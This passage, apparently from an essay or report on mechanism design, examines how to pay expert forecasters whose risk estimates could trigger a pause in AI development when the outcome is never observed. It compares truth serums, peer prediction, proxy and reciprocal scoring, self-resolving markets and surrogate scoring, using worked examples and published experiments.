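Lehmann objects that most of these experiments didn't test the truth serum's payments. The researchers told people that they would earn most by being truthful, but didn't explain the formula. People who believed this had a reason to be honest even if the payments were random. Lehmann calls this technique the "intimidation method" and concludes that it works well, but that its success is not evidence for the formula.

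Frank and colleagues' results support the objection. In an experiment with dice, they showed one group the current score for each possible answer and gave another only the statement about a truth-detecting algorithm. Both groups were more honest than the control group, and seeing the scores made no significant difference.

The objection doesn't apply to Weaver and Prelec's third experiment. They gave 27 people the same list of real and invented items and showed them what they had earned after each one, but said nothing about honesty or how the payments were calculated. Overall, people claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, fewer than the earlier control group but more than the group that had heard the reassurance. Their claims fell as the survey went on, and by the last quarter they were claiming fewer invented items than either group, though the difference was significant only against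 the control group.

So people can learn to be honest from the payments alone, but a trigger panel would not give them the same chance. These 27 participants answered 60 similar questions and got immediate feedback. They made no predictions, and the researchers took the scores from people in the previous experiment, most of whom had been honest, so the participants could not settle on false answers together.

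A related method, *peer betting*, has passed a stricter test. It has people bet on how many others will give a certain answer. Lehmann describes an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, who explained the payments in full and didn't hint that honesty was best. Participants had to work out which of two boxes the researchers had chosen, and could do an unpaid task to draw a marble from that box as evidence. People paid by peer betting did more of these tasks than people on a flat fee, but fewer than people paid for being right. In a separate study, a very similar method had no effect on honesty.

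Organisers could still assure respondents that honesty earns the highest reward, but experts might look up the formula. The assurance is true only if the other respondents are honest and the assumptions hold. In the panel of ten above, it would be false for every forecaster who had found nothing. Lehmann warns that overusing the assurance could teach people to distrust the organisers.

### From personal facts to expert guesses

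People in the recognition experiments already knew the honest answer, but forecasters have to look for evidence first. In the large-panel example, a forecaster who looks for evidence and reports it honestly earns an average answer score of 0.09, while one who says "no" without looking earns −0.07. If a search costs $2,000, the organisers would have to pay a little over $12,000 per point to make it worthwhile through the answer score alone. At that rate, a forecaster who honestly answered "yes" when few colleagues had found anything would lose about $4,400, unless the organisers added a fixed sum to everyone's pay.

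The serum can reward expertise that most of the panel lacks. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. Under a method that rewards agreement, an expert may do better by saying Florida. Now suppose 20% of respondents know the answer and correctly predict that 20% will say Maine, while the other 80% say Florida and predict only 5% for Maine. Under the truth serum, Maine scores 1.11 and Florida −0.14, because more people say Maine than the Florida respondents predicted.

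A forecaster who alone has seen a confidential test result doesn't have that advantage. Suppose the result tells them nothing about what their colleagues have found, so they still see only a one-in-seven chance that most of the panel will say "yes". They expect a score of −0.20 for an honest "yes" and −0.07 for "no". As under peer prediction, they do better by saying "no", because the serum rewards evidence only if it also helps predict other people's answers.

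The truth serum also stops working if everyone already knows what the panel thinks. Specialists in AI risk publish their views. If all of them know that 30% of the panel puts the risk above 20%, they all predict 30%, and both "yes" and "no" score zero. In a large panel, nobody then loses anything by giving a false answer.

Rare events need particularly large panels, because few people may say "yes". If 100 respondents all predict that 1% of the panel will say "yes", a single "yes" scores zero, but a second raises the score for both to 0.69. Frank and colleagues could recruit thousands of people to flip coins, but far fewer people are qualified to judge the safety of an unreleased AI system.

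There is little direct evidence on how well the Bayesian truth serum works for forecasting. Lehmann describes a 2018 test by Lee, Danileiko and Vi, who told people that honesty would be rewarded and asked them to predict American football results. Respondents who called themselves extremely knowledgeable did slightly worse than media experts.

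## Scoring forecasters against another group's forecast

The truth serum needs answers in categories, and peer prediction can handle probabilities only roughly. The organisers could instead ask for a percentage and score it against one from people who should know more, such as a large crowd, a team of proven forecasters, or someone who has already read everyone else's reports. Like the other two methods, this doesn't require waiting for an outcome. But a forecaster who has evidence that the reference group lacks may earn more by leaving that evidence out of their forecast.

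### A crowd's forecast in place of the outcome

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, start from the quadratic rule and put another number where the outcome would go. If a forecaster reports y and the substitute is z, the payment is

1 − (y − z)².

This rule is provably strictly proper exactly when the substitute is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true probability, even if it is wrong on any single occasion. Suppose the true risk is 30% and the substitute is equally likely to be 15% or 45%. A report of 30% scores 0.978 either way, while a report of 15% or 45% scores 0.955 on average.

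The substitute could be a related event, but Witkowski and colleagues tested a forecast combined from many people's reports. The simplest combination is the average, which is usually biased. In the truth serum example, forecasters who found alarming evidence put the risk at 30% and the others put it at 7%. Anyone who knew the system was flawed would put the risk at about 48%, and anyone who knew it was sound would put it at about 5%. A large, honest crowd would average 25% for a flawed system and 9% for a sound one. The average is too low for the flawed system and too high for the sound one because each person has seen only one piece of evidence.

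This caution gives forecasters a reason to misreport. Someone who has found alarming evidence expects the others to average 18.5%, so 18.5% is also their best report. If the others reason the same way, their average moves closer to what everyone thought at the start, and the best report moves with it. This continues until everyone gives the same number regardless of what they have found. Lehmann cites a proof by Waggoner and Chen that paying people for agreement can, at best, reveal what they all know already.

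The problem would disappear if the organisers could pool the crowd's evidence correctly. The pooled figure would then be about 48% for a flawed system and 5% for a sound one. A forecaster with alarming evidence thinks there is a 57% chance that the system is flawed, so they expect the pooled figure to average 30%, which matches their own estimate.

Witkowski and colleagues try to get closer to this by *extremizing* the average, or pushing it away from 50%. If the average is m, they use m² ÷ (m² + (1 − m)²). This worked well on questions about world politics, but it could be badly wrong for a rare disaster. In the example, it would turn the crowd's 25% for a flawed system into 10%, when the correct figure is 48%. The forecaster with alarming evidence would then do best by reporting about 6%. For rare events, the organisers should instead push the average away from the usual risk, which they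 may not know.

Witkowski and colleagues accept that any such combination will be slightly biased, but they think forecasters are unlikely to know what the bias is, and forecasters couldn't exploit it without knowing. They also concede that, like peer prediction, the method has equilibria in which people don't tell the truth.

Their own test checked how well the scores measure skill. It used 5,728 forecasts by 426 people on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament that supplied forecasts to US intelligence agencies. Scores against the extremized average predicted people's accuracy on other questions almost as well as scores against real outcomes did. The test did not check whether the scores encourage honesty, because these people had made their forecasts for the original tournament and had no reason to guess what the crowd would say.

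Lehmann reports that Atanasov and colleagues (2025) compared payment rules for forecasts of unlikely events, the kind that matters most for a pause. Proxy scoring made forecasts significantly more accurate than a flat fee did, and about as accurate as the usual quadratic scoring did. In an earlier study, Court and colleagues (2018) paid people for coming close to the group's median forecast of Australian box office takings. The participants beat random guessing, but they were much more accurate on other questions, for which the researchers paid them by the real outcome. Lehmann notes that those questions may have been easier.

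Proxy scores could also fill the gaps that pauses leave in track records. In the earlier example of 100 projects, the careful and complacent forecasters had identical records because the 20 dangerous projects never went ahead. If the panel put the risk of each dangerous project at 40%, the careful forecaster would score 1 on each and the complacent one 0.88. However, if the panel was wrong about those projects, the scores would reward forecasters who made the same mistake.

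Scoring forecasters against another group's forecast matters for Abaluck's proposal, in which AI models make the forecasts. *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* scores each language model against an extremized combination of other models' forecasts, and finds that these scores correlate strongly with scores based on real outcomes. The method is useful for ranking models quickly, but it would not reveal a danger that all the models overlooked.

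### Predicting the other team's median

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) rely on a well-chosen reference group. They recruit people with strong forecasting records, split them into two separate teams, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. They use the median because a few extreme forecasts can't move it much. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, each person's best prediction of the other team's median is their own best estimate.

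The difficulty is that any shared answer can score well. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. All three could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If they win a prize only when they agree, each of these answers is an equilibrium.

Suppose Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and that anyone who does it will reach the same forecast. If the prize is worth the effort, the only equilibrium is for all three to do the work. Anna's reputation for diligence can therefore lead the others to be diligent too. But careful people often reach very different forecasts on questions about AI, so assuming that they will agree is a strong assumption.

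Karger and colleagues also model forecasters who care about the truth for its own sake. These forecasters report a weighted average of their own best estimate and what they expect others to say. In the model these two numbers are the same, because nobody starts with any idea of the answer, so each person's evidence is their best guide to everyone else's. For a rare disaster the two numbers differ, because everyone starts from a low figure and a person with alarming evidence expects others to be less alarmed. In the example with beliefs of 30% and 7%, people who cared equally about the truth and about matching the average would report about 23% and 9%.

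### Ten questions and three ways to pay

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers they could check. They recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept 1,284 after removing those who rushed, failed basic checks or gave impossible answers. Each person made ten forecasts for 30 June, including Covid cases in New York, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each, they gave a best estimate and four other figures to show how uncertain they were.

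Everyone received $5, and five people in each group won $100. One group's prizes went to the most accurate forecasters, and another's to those whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding results in earlier tournaments. In a control group, a lottery decided the winners. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions and competed for prizes based on real outcomes.

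The table gives each group's median error relative to the control group's average. Lower numbers are better. The control group's median is below zero because a few very poor forecasters raised its average.

| Group | People | Error in best estimates | Error across all five figures | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (lottery) | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
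| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Both scored groups did significantly better than the control group. They did not differ significantly from each other on best estimates, which Karger and colleagues had chosen in advance as their main measure. Across all five figures, the people scored against outcomes did significantly better than the other scored group.

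Part of the improvement may have come from the instructions. The researchers told people in the reciprocal group that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible, and that strong performers could join future competitions as superforecasters. They asked the control group to answer naturally, as if talking with friends. As in the truth serum experiments, the effect of the payment formula is hard to separate from the effect of being told to aim for the truth.

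Lehmann's more serious objection is that the study did not really test two groups predicting each other, because participants were predicting people whom the researchers had described as exceptionally accurate. If they believed that description, matching the superforecasters was nearly the same task as finding the right answer. Two equally skilled teams would have less reason to treat each other's median as the truth and more reason to guess at each other's habits and mistakes.

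Unlike a trigger panel, the superforecasters in the reference group were also competing on real outcomes, so they could not profit from settling on a convenient answer. The questions concerned public facts, and each came with a link to past data, so few participants could have had evidence that the superforecasters lacked. The experiment shows that people will make an effort to match respected forecasters, but it doesn't test whether two groups of experts would share information that only one of them has.

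### Two teams and thirteen Covid policies

The second study was closer to a trigger panel because it used two real teams and questions whose answers nobody could fully check. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen people with excellent forecasting records. Over two weeks, the teams forecast US Covid deaths for 2020 and 2021, then forecast them again assuming the government immediately adopted a particular policy. The teams considered eleven single policies, such as a mask mandate or closing schools, and two packages that combined several.

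For the first four days, people worked alone. After that they could see their own team's forecasts and discuss them, but they had no contact with the other team. Each person's bonus depended on how close their forecasts were to the other team's median.

The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order. The rankings based on their central estimates had a correlation of 0.83 for deaths prevented in 2020 and 0.85 for 2021, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlations were lower for their more optimistic and pessimistic estimates for 2020, at 0.60 and 0.74. The forecasters expected a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths in 2020, more than 40,000. They expected a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to prevent almost none that year.

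Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because both teams could read the same epidemiological models and news reports. The only forecasts that could be checked against outcomes were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but there had already been almost 317,000 deaths by the end of September. The typical forecaster had given only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths that year.

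Karger and colleagues compared the policy rankings with later research. Some of it agreed, for example in finding that banning gatherings of more than 50 people did relatively little. But the forecasters thought the stay-at-home order was the best single policy, whereas several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest the studies looked at looser rules than the one in the question. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that even close agreement with the research would not be very impressive, because forecasters could have found the best paper and copied its results.

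Afterwards, 19 of the forecasters completed an anonymous survey about their honesty. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, though on average the difference was only about 15%. When asked for reasons, seven people said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. Four thought the other team might be biased, and three thought they might know something the other team didn't.

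In their 2022 plan for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues propose using the method for the kind of disaster a pause is meant to prevent. Top forecasters would predict each other's judgments about long-range scenarios and about which measures would reduce the risk most. Karger and colleagues argue that even modest gains in knowledge, useful only for planning one to five years ahead, could save an enormous number of lives in expectation. But a strong record on elections or oil prices may be weak evidence that a forecaster can judge an unreleased AI system.

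### Evidence the other team lacks

The three people who thought they knew something extra had found the main weakness of scoring against another forecast, which is that it can discourage forecasters from using knowledge the other group lacks. Lehmann illustrates this with a game in which two players earn points by giving the same label to a picture. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx will probably write "lynx", because the other player is unlikely to know the exact species.

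Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. They give the example of a forecaster who has read a useful article in a language that few others know. If each of the 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the forecaster can safely use it.

That reply is much weaker for a panel of ten. With five people on the other team, the chance that they all miss the article is 59%. Consider again the panel where nine people believe 18% and the tenth has seen an alarming test result and believes 40%. Suppose anyone on the other team who finds the same result persuades the whole team to say 40%. The tenth forecaster then expects the other team's median to be 27%, so 27% is their best report under a quadratic payment. The panel's average would be 18.9%, and the work would continue.

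If the tenth forecaster first convinces their four teammates, all five do best by reporting 27%. The average then rises to 22.5%, which is enough to trigger a pause, so sharing information within teams helps. But if the result is confidential and nobody on the other team could have seen it, all five do best by reporting 18%, and the warning is lost.

*Mantic Monday 11/15* jokes that ignoring secret knowledge, taken to the limit, amounts to a ban on insider trading. Such a ban might be desirable in a financial market, but a safety panel needs its insiders' evidence.

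Proxy scoring against a large crowd is a partial solution. A forecaster can safely report private evidence if the crowd will reach the same conclusion from its own evidence, as in the example where the correctly pooled forecast averaged 30%. This doesn't work for a flaw that only one confidential test can reveal. The reference forecasters then have to see the insider's report before they make their own forecasts.

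### Markets that settle on their last forecast

Srinivasan and colleagues use this idea in their *self-resolving prediction market*. Forecasters report one at a time, and each sees all the earlier reports. After every report, the market has a fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the organisers pay the earlier forecasters using the last report in place of the outcome, and the last few forecasters receive a flat fee. The market's pooled forecast is the last report rather than an average, because the last person could take everyone's evidence into account.

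Each scored forecaster is paid for improving on the report just before theirs. If the previous report was p, the forecaster's own report is q and the last report is r, the payment is

r × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − r) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)).

With natural logarithms, a forecaster who raises the market's estimate from 10% to 30% earns 0.36 if the last report is 45% and loses 0.18 if it is 5%. For any given last report, the payment is highest when the forecaster's report matches it, so the best report is the average value the forecaster expects for the last report.

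An honest forecaster expects a better-informed person's later estimate to equal their own, on average. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 30% and knows that later evidence will move a well-informed person to either 45% or 15%, with equal chances. The forecaster's best forecast of that person's estimate is still 30%. If they expected further evidence to raise the estimate on average, they should have raised their own already. This is why forecasters can be scored against the estimate of someone who has seen all their evidence and more, instead of against the truth.

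However, the forecaster can also influence the last report by lying. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the market starts at 50%. The first forecaster's evidence will lead them to believe either 49% or 99%, and the next person will learn almost nothing new. Suppose the first forecaster believes 49%. If they report 49%, the next person will report about the same, and the first forecaster will earn almost nothing. If they report 99%, the next person will believe them and repeat it, and the first forecaster will earn about 0.64 under the formula above.

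The remedy is to have many other people, each with fresh evidence, report between a forecaster and the last one, so that a false report has little effect on the last report. The final few forecasters get a flat fee because too few people report after them. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, if enough people report in between, honest reporting is an equilibrium in which every lie costs the forecaster money.

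The gap may need to be very long. Suppose the market is about whether the AI system is flawed, and that 80% of forecasters find alarming evidence if it is flawed and 10% do if it is sound. The formula of Srinivasan and colleagues then guarantees honesty only for people with at least ten others after them, which rules out everyone on a panel of ten. If the evidence is weaker, so that 40% find something alarming in a flawed system and 20% in a sound one, the number needed after them rises to 133. These are safe upper limits, and fewer people might be enough in practice.

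A market that scored an average of ten people and paid a flat fee to another ten would need a 5% chance of closing after each report. Every forecaster would have a 40% chance of getting only the flat fee. That wouldn't distort their reports, but it would give them less reason to look for evidence unless the organisers raised the other payments to compensate. The organisers could instead put trusted people in the last ten places, since whoever reports last decides what everyone else earns.

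The market also discourages forecasters from all repeating the same number. If they did, nobody would improve on the report before theirs, so everyone after the first person would earn zero, which is less than honest forecasters expect to earn. It is important to score everyone against the same final report. If the organisers instead scored each person against someone a fixed, even number of places later, forecasters could alternate between 0% and 100%. Each person's report would then be the opposite of the previous one but match the one used to score it, and their calculated payment would be infinite.

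### What the later forecasters must believe

In a market, withheld evidence is less of a problem because later forecasters can learn from an earlier forecast without seeing the evidence behind it. When the insider who has seen the confidential test raises the market's forecast from 18% to 40%, the others infer that the insider found something serious. This works only if everyone has the same prior and knows how strongly each kind of evidence should change a forecast.

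Specialists in AI risk differ in much more than their evidence. Suppose the insider thinks the last person is equally likely to be someone who would accept the warning and say 40%, or a sceptic who would say 10% whatever the insider reported. The insider then expects the last report to average 25%, so they do best by reporting 25%, even though they believe the probability is 40%. A longer market doesn't help if the sceptic might still come last. Lehmann notes that respondents in published data often start from very different beliefs.

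Srinivasan and colleagues also assume that each forecaster's evidence is independent of the others' once the outcome is known. If ten people each ran their own test, their evidence might come close to this when the outcome is whether the system is flawed, but not when it is whether the system causes a disaster. A flawed system might cause no disaster by luck, and the test results would still tend to agree because they all reflected the flaw. The organisers would do better to run the market on whether the system is flawed and work out the risk of disaster from the result.

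If several people rely on the same test, the market can become badly overconfident. In the truth serum example, one alarming result puts the risk of disaster at 30%, two independent ones put it at about 45%, and three put it at 48%. If three forecasters have all read the same test report, but each assumes that the others ran their own tests, the market rises to 48% when the evidence supports only 30%. If later forecasters make the same mistake, the last forecaster's report will also be too high, and everyone who contributed to the error will be paid for it.

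Srinivasan and colleagues point out that ordinary prediction markets need the same kind of independence to guarantee honest trading. But an ordinary market pays according to what happened, so people who notice a shared mistake can profit by correcting it. In a self-resolving market, they profit only if the last forecaster also notices the mistake.

### Markets without an outcome in practice

Srinivasan and colleagues leave experiments to future work, but other researchers have tested simpler markets that pay out at the closing price. Lehmann describes a randomised trial by Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), in which people traded with play money on the share of black balls in an urn. Each trader saw some draws from the urn as well as the market price. A market that closed at a random time and paid its final price was as accurate as a normal one. But very few participants passed a test of whether they understood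 the rules, and many may have traded as if the urn's real contents would decide their winnings.

In an earlier experiment with only 78 people, Slamka and colleagues (2012) compared three kinds of market that pay traders without using outcomes. All three did slightly worse than a normal market. On yes-or-no questions they did no better than chance, so the traders may have had no useful knowledge for any market to aggregate.

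Forsell and colleagues (2019) had to settle a real market this way. They had let researchers bet on which studies would replicate in Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated earlier psychology experiments. The replications took much longer than planned, so the organisers paid the traders according to the final prices. None of the participating psychologists objected, and the market predicted 75% of the results correctly. Lehmann points out that this is weak evidence about self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected the replications to decide their pay. If they had known that the final prices would decide it, they would have had a reason to bet on what other psychologists would think.

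## Scoring against an event that the pause does not prevent

The organisers can avoid paying people to guess each other's opinions if they find a *proxy*, which is something related to the disaster that will become known even after a pause. Suppose an independent laboratory will run a safety test on the developer's current model next month, whether or not the work stops. The forecasters report the chance that the model will fail, and the organisers pay them under the quadratic rule when the result arrives. The organisers then use the test forecast to estimate the risk of disaster.

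Because the test has a real result, an honest forecast of it earns the most whatever the other forecasters report, and the decision to pause doesn't change the payment. The scheme is also easy to explain. Lehmann blames the weak evidence for most payment schemes mainly on their complexity, since people who can't tell how their answers affect their pay have no reason to respond to the incentive. However, it is difficult to infer the probability of the disaster from a forecast of the test.

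### From the proxy back to the risk

Let p be the risk of disaster if the work continues. Let a be the chance that the model fails the test if the disaster would have happened, and b the chance that it fails if the disaster would not have happened. The overall chance of a failed test, r, combines the two cases:

r = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

Subtracting b from both sides gives r − b = p × (a − b), and therefore

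p = (r − b) ÷ (a − b).

If a is 0.8, b is 0.1 and the panel puts the chance of a failed test at 24%, the risk is 0.14 ÷ 0.7, or 20%, which is just enough to stop the work. But if b is really 0.15, the risk is 0.09 ÷ 0.65, or about 14%, and the pause should not have started. The false alarm would have come entirely from the organisers' figure for b, and the forecasters would still have earned their money by predicting the test correctly.

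The method can bring out evidence that only one person has. In the panel where nine people believe the risk is 18% and the tenth, who has seen an alarming result, believes it is 40%, the honest forecasts of the test are 22.6% and 38%. They average 24.1%, which converts to the same 20.2% risk as before. The tenth forecaster doesn't need to worry that no colleague knows about the result, as long as the laboratory's test can detect the same danger.

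The formula works only if a forecaster's evidence affects their forecast of the test solely by changing how likely they think the disaster is. Otherwise the method fails badly. Suppose the tenth forecaster puts the risk of disaster at 40% but knows that the flaw won't show up in this test, and so gives the model only a 10% chance of failing it. An honest forecast of 10% then converts to a risk of zero. The organisers could ask each forecaster for their own values of a and b, but they couldn't score the answers, because both values depend on whether the disaster would have happened.

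The organisers could estimate b by testing systems that turned out to be harmless. Even with 100 such systems, a measured failure rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, too large to distinguish 0.10 from 0.15. They can't estimate a in the same way, because no AI system has yet caused a disaster of the kind in question. If the panel forecasts 24% and b is 0.1, the risk is 16% if a is 1 and 35% if a is 0.5.

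At low risks, errors in b matter even more. A 2% risk corresponds to a forecast of 11.4%, compared with 10% for no risk, so overestimating b by 1.4 percentage points would make the calculated risk zero. If the forecast were below b, the formula would give a negative risk.

Tests also detect flaws rather than disasters, so the organisers should first use the forecast of a failed test to work out the chance of a flaw, and then use that chance to work out the risk of disaster, as in a self-resolving market. Suppose flawed systems fail the test 80% of the time and sound ones 10%, and the risk of disaster is 48% for flawed systems and 5% for sound ones, as in the truth serum example. A 20% risk of disaster then corresponds to a chance of a flaw of about 35%, and so to a forecast of about 34% that the test will fail. Organisers who meant to stop the work at a 20% risk, but treated 80% and 10% as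 the failure rates for systems that would and would not cause a disaster, would stop it at a forecast of 24%.

A proxy weakens the reward for accuracy. Someone who believes the risk is 40% and wants to report 35% only has to lower their forecast of the test from 38% to 34.5%. This reduces their expected reward by 0.0012, instead of the 0.0025 they would lose if scored on the event itself, so the organisers would have to double the payments to restore the original incentive. If a and b were only 0.1 apart, they would have to multiply the payments by 100.

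### Replacing the lottery with a sealed signal

Proxies can also replace the lottery in decision markets. Wang and Pfeiffer start with a company that is choosing between two product lines and has a rough signal of how well one of them will do. The company keeps this signal private and asks experts to forecast it. The experts report in turn and earn money by improving on the previous forecast, as in a self-resolving market. The company can pay them all without waiting to see how either product sells, and then choose whichever looks better.

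On the AI panel, the organisers could commission a safety test, seal the result and ask the forecasters to predict it. The organisers wouldn't need to let any dangerous project continue. A third party should hold the result, since Wang and Pfeiffer assume that whoever holds the signal, here the test result, will reveal it honestly.

The organisers should then also use the test result to decide whether to pause. With a 24% forecast that the model will fail, the risk rises from 20% to 67% if it fails and falls to 5% if it passes. With a test this informative, the decision would depend little on the panel's forecast. A failure would justify a pause unless the panel had put the risk below 3%, and a pass would justify continuing unless the panel had put it above 53%. A less informative test would leave more for the panel to decide, but the organisers would have to pay more to get honest forecasts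 of the result.

If the organisers have no signal, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest recruiting an adviser and giving them a share of the organisers' gains. The adviser reports what they have found, and the other experts forecast that report. Only one person needs a share, which avoids the unsolved problem of dividing credit among several advisers. But, as with any share in the outcome, the organisers would need an agreed value for a pause. The adviser would also have no reason to be honest unless their report might change the decision. If the other experts are alarmed enough that the work will stop anyway, the adviser earns the same whatever they say.

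The remaining version takes *two peers* out of the panel and pays them by peer prediction, for instance by Dasgupta and Ghosh's method. The other experts forecast what one of the peers will report. Nobody has to wait for an outcome, but the organisers need earlier questions of a similar kind to detect blind agreement. On a panel of ten, eight people's pay would depend on one colleague's report. Wang and Pfeiffer warn that the peers must not collude with each other, and that the forecasters must not collude with the peers or the adviser.

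Wang and Pfeiffer tested only the version in which the organisers have their own signal, using computer programs instead of people. Three programs and a simulated decision-maker repeatedly chose between two options, using signals that were right two-thirds of the time. After about five million rounds, the forecasts had settled and the decisions were as good as those of a statistical model that could see all the signals.

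The simulated decision-maker learned how to interpret the forecasts by seeing the outcomes of millions of earlier choices. The organisers of an AI panel would have no such record and would have to guess a and b. The programs also had no stake in the decision. So the simulation supports the mathematics, but it provides little evidence about a panel of experts making one decision.

The payments can also be erratic. In one of Wang and Pfeiffer's examples, an expert correctly favours the better option but earns nothing, because the decision-maker's signal happens to concern the other one. This would be less of a problem for a pause trigger, since only forecasts about continuing the work matter.

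### Correcting the payment for a noisy answer

Organisers who are confident about a and b can ask forecasters for the risk itself and correct for the proxy's errors in the payment. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, call this a *surrogate scoring rule*. It treats the proxy as an imperfect version of the true answer, with a known rate for each kind of error. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.1, the proxy misses 20% of disasters and gives a false alarm in 10% of other cases.

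Let S₁ be what the quadratic rule would pay for a report if the disaster happened, and S₀ what it would pay if it didn't. The organisers pay

- ((1 − b) × S₁ − (1 − a) × S₀) ÷ (a − b) if the model fails the test,
- (a × S₀ − b × S₁) ÷ (a − b) if it passes.

A forecaster who believes the risk is 30% expects the model to fail 31% of the time.

| Reported risk | Payment if the model fails | Payment if it passes | Expected payment at a belief of 30% |
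|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.29 | 1.14 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.19 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.97 | **0.79** |
| 60% | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The expected payments are the same as if the organisers could see whether the disaster would have happened, because the test's errors cancel out on average. The method fails only when the two error rates add up to 1, because then a equals b and the test gives no information about the disaster.

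A weak proxy makes the payments far more variable. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, a forecaster who reports 30% loses 2.69 when the model fails and earns 1.31 when it passes. The average is still 0.79, but few experts would agree to pay the organisers several times their normal fee because of one test.

A mistake about b is also easier to correct when the organisers ask only about the test, which makes that the better method for a pause trigger. Suppose they ask about the risk itself and set b at 0.10, but the forecasters know that the correct figure is 0.15. Someone who believes the risk is 14% then earns the most by reporting 20%. If the organisers discover their mistake later, they can't tell which forecasters allowed for it. If they had asked only about the test, the forecasts would still be honest, and they could redo the calculation with the right figure.

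Liu and Chen also propose using a colleague's report as the noisy answer and estimating its error rates from many questions. The organisers then need to know only whether "yes" or "no" is the more common true answer. On seven sets of human judgments, the resulting scores ranked reports much as scores based on the real answers did. But like Kong's method, this one doesn't protect against someone who lies only about the project they care about.

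*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that used surrogate scores in practice. The project asked people how confident they were in published scientific claims, many of which nobody would ever check, and gave more weight to forecasters with higher scores. The paper says that the hard part is finding a stand-in answer with known error rates. It also says that the project couldn't be sure it had identified the real experts, because it had no true answers to compare with.

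### Matching people who give the same answer

*Choice-matching*, which Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues proposed in 2019, does not need a and b. Each person answers a question that nobody can check and does a second task that the organisers can score, such as making a forecast. Their payment depends partly on their own score on that task and partly on the average score of the other people who gave the same answer to the unverifiable question.

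Suppose the organisers ask people whether the risk is above 20% and how likely the safety test is to fail. People who believe the risk is 30% answer "yes" and give the test a 31% chance of failure. People who believe the risk is 7% answer "no" and give the test about a 15% chance of failure. Each person gets half their own score plus half the average score of those who gave the same yes-or-no answer.

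A worried forecaster thinks 31% is the best forecast, and so expects people who say "yes" to score higher than those who say "no". Saying "no" would lower this forecaster's expected score by about 0.013. An unworried forecaster would lose about the same by saying "yes". Neither has to know how the organisers would convert the test result into a risk.

This method works only if people who agree about the risk also agree about the test. The forecaster in the earlier example believes the risk is high but knows that the test won't detect the flaw. They expect the model to fail the test only 10% of the time, so they think the people who say "no" have made the better forecasts. They can earn about 0.02 more by also saying "no", which hides the evidence the organisers need.

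Choice-matching has another problem if only the tenth forecaster believes the risk is above 20%. Nobody else says "yes", so there is no average score on which to base the tenth forecaster's payment. Like the truth serum, choice-matching would need a trigger based on the number of "yes" answers.

### Which proxies would work for an AI pause?

Wang and Pfeiffer require a proxy that the organisers can verify and that correlates with how good the decision is. For a pause, the proxy must also be equally likely whether or not the work stops, and people with a stake must not be able to influence it. No obvious candidate meets all these conditions.

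| Proxy | Does it track the risk? | Does the pause affect it? | Who could influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety test on the current model | Partly, but the new system may have new dangers | No, if the organisers fix the test and date beforehand | The developer, by training the model to pass |
| Near-miss incidents | Well, if disasters have the same causes | Yes, if it reduces or changes the use of AI | Anyone who reports incidents |
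| The same disaster at a developer that hasn't paused | Well, if the two systems are similar | Only if others stop too | Mainly the other developer |
| An early step towards the disaster | Less well the earlier the step | Less the earlier the step | Often the developer |
| A later expert panel's verdict | As well as the experts can judge | Indirectly, because the disaster didn't happen | Whoever chooses or lobbies the experts |

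*Near misses* show why the pause must not affect the proxy. Suppose the pause would halve the chance of a serious incident in the next year. A panel that puts the risk of disaster at 30% would expect a 31% chance of an incident if the work continued and a 15.5% chance if it stopped. If the panel forecasts 31%, the work is paused and the chance falls to 15.5%. If it forecasts 15.5%, that converts to a disaster risk of 8%, which is too low to trigger the pause, so the work continues and the chance is 31%. The organisers would again have a question with no consistent answer.

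Developers could also conceal incidents. If they reported only half and the forecasters expected this, a 20% risk would produce a forecast of 12%. The organisers would infer a risk of 3% from that forecast.

A disaster at another developer is the closest substitute for the missing outcome. The organisers wouldn't add to the danger by watching a project they had no power to stop. But they might have to wait two years for an answer, and a worldwide pause would leave no project to watch. In Abaluck's example, the event that settled the payments would also kill a million people.

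For *early steps*, the organisers have to compromise between choosing an event that the pause won't prevent and choosing one close to the disaster. In the biological example, they might ask whether people with no training can use the current model to complete part of a supervised laboratory exercise. A pause wouldn't prevent that, but success would still be far from a disaster. A real outbreak would be much better evidence, but a pause meant to prevent the disaster should prevent the outbreak too.

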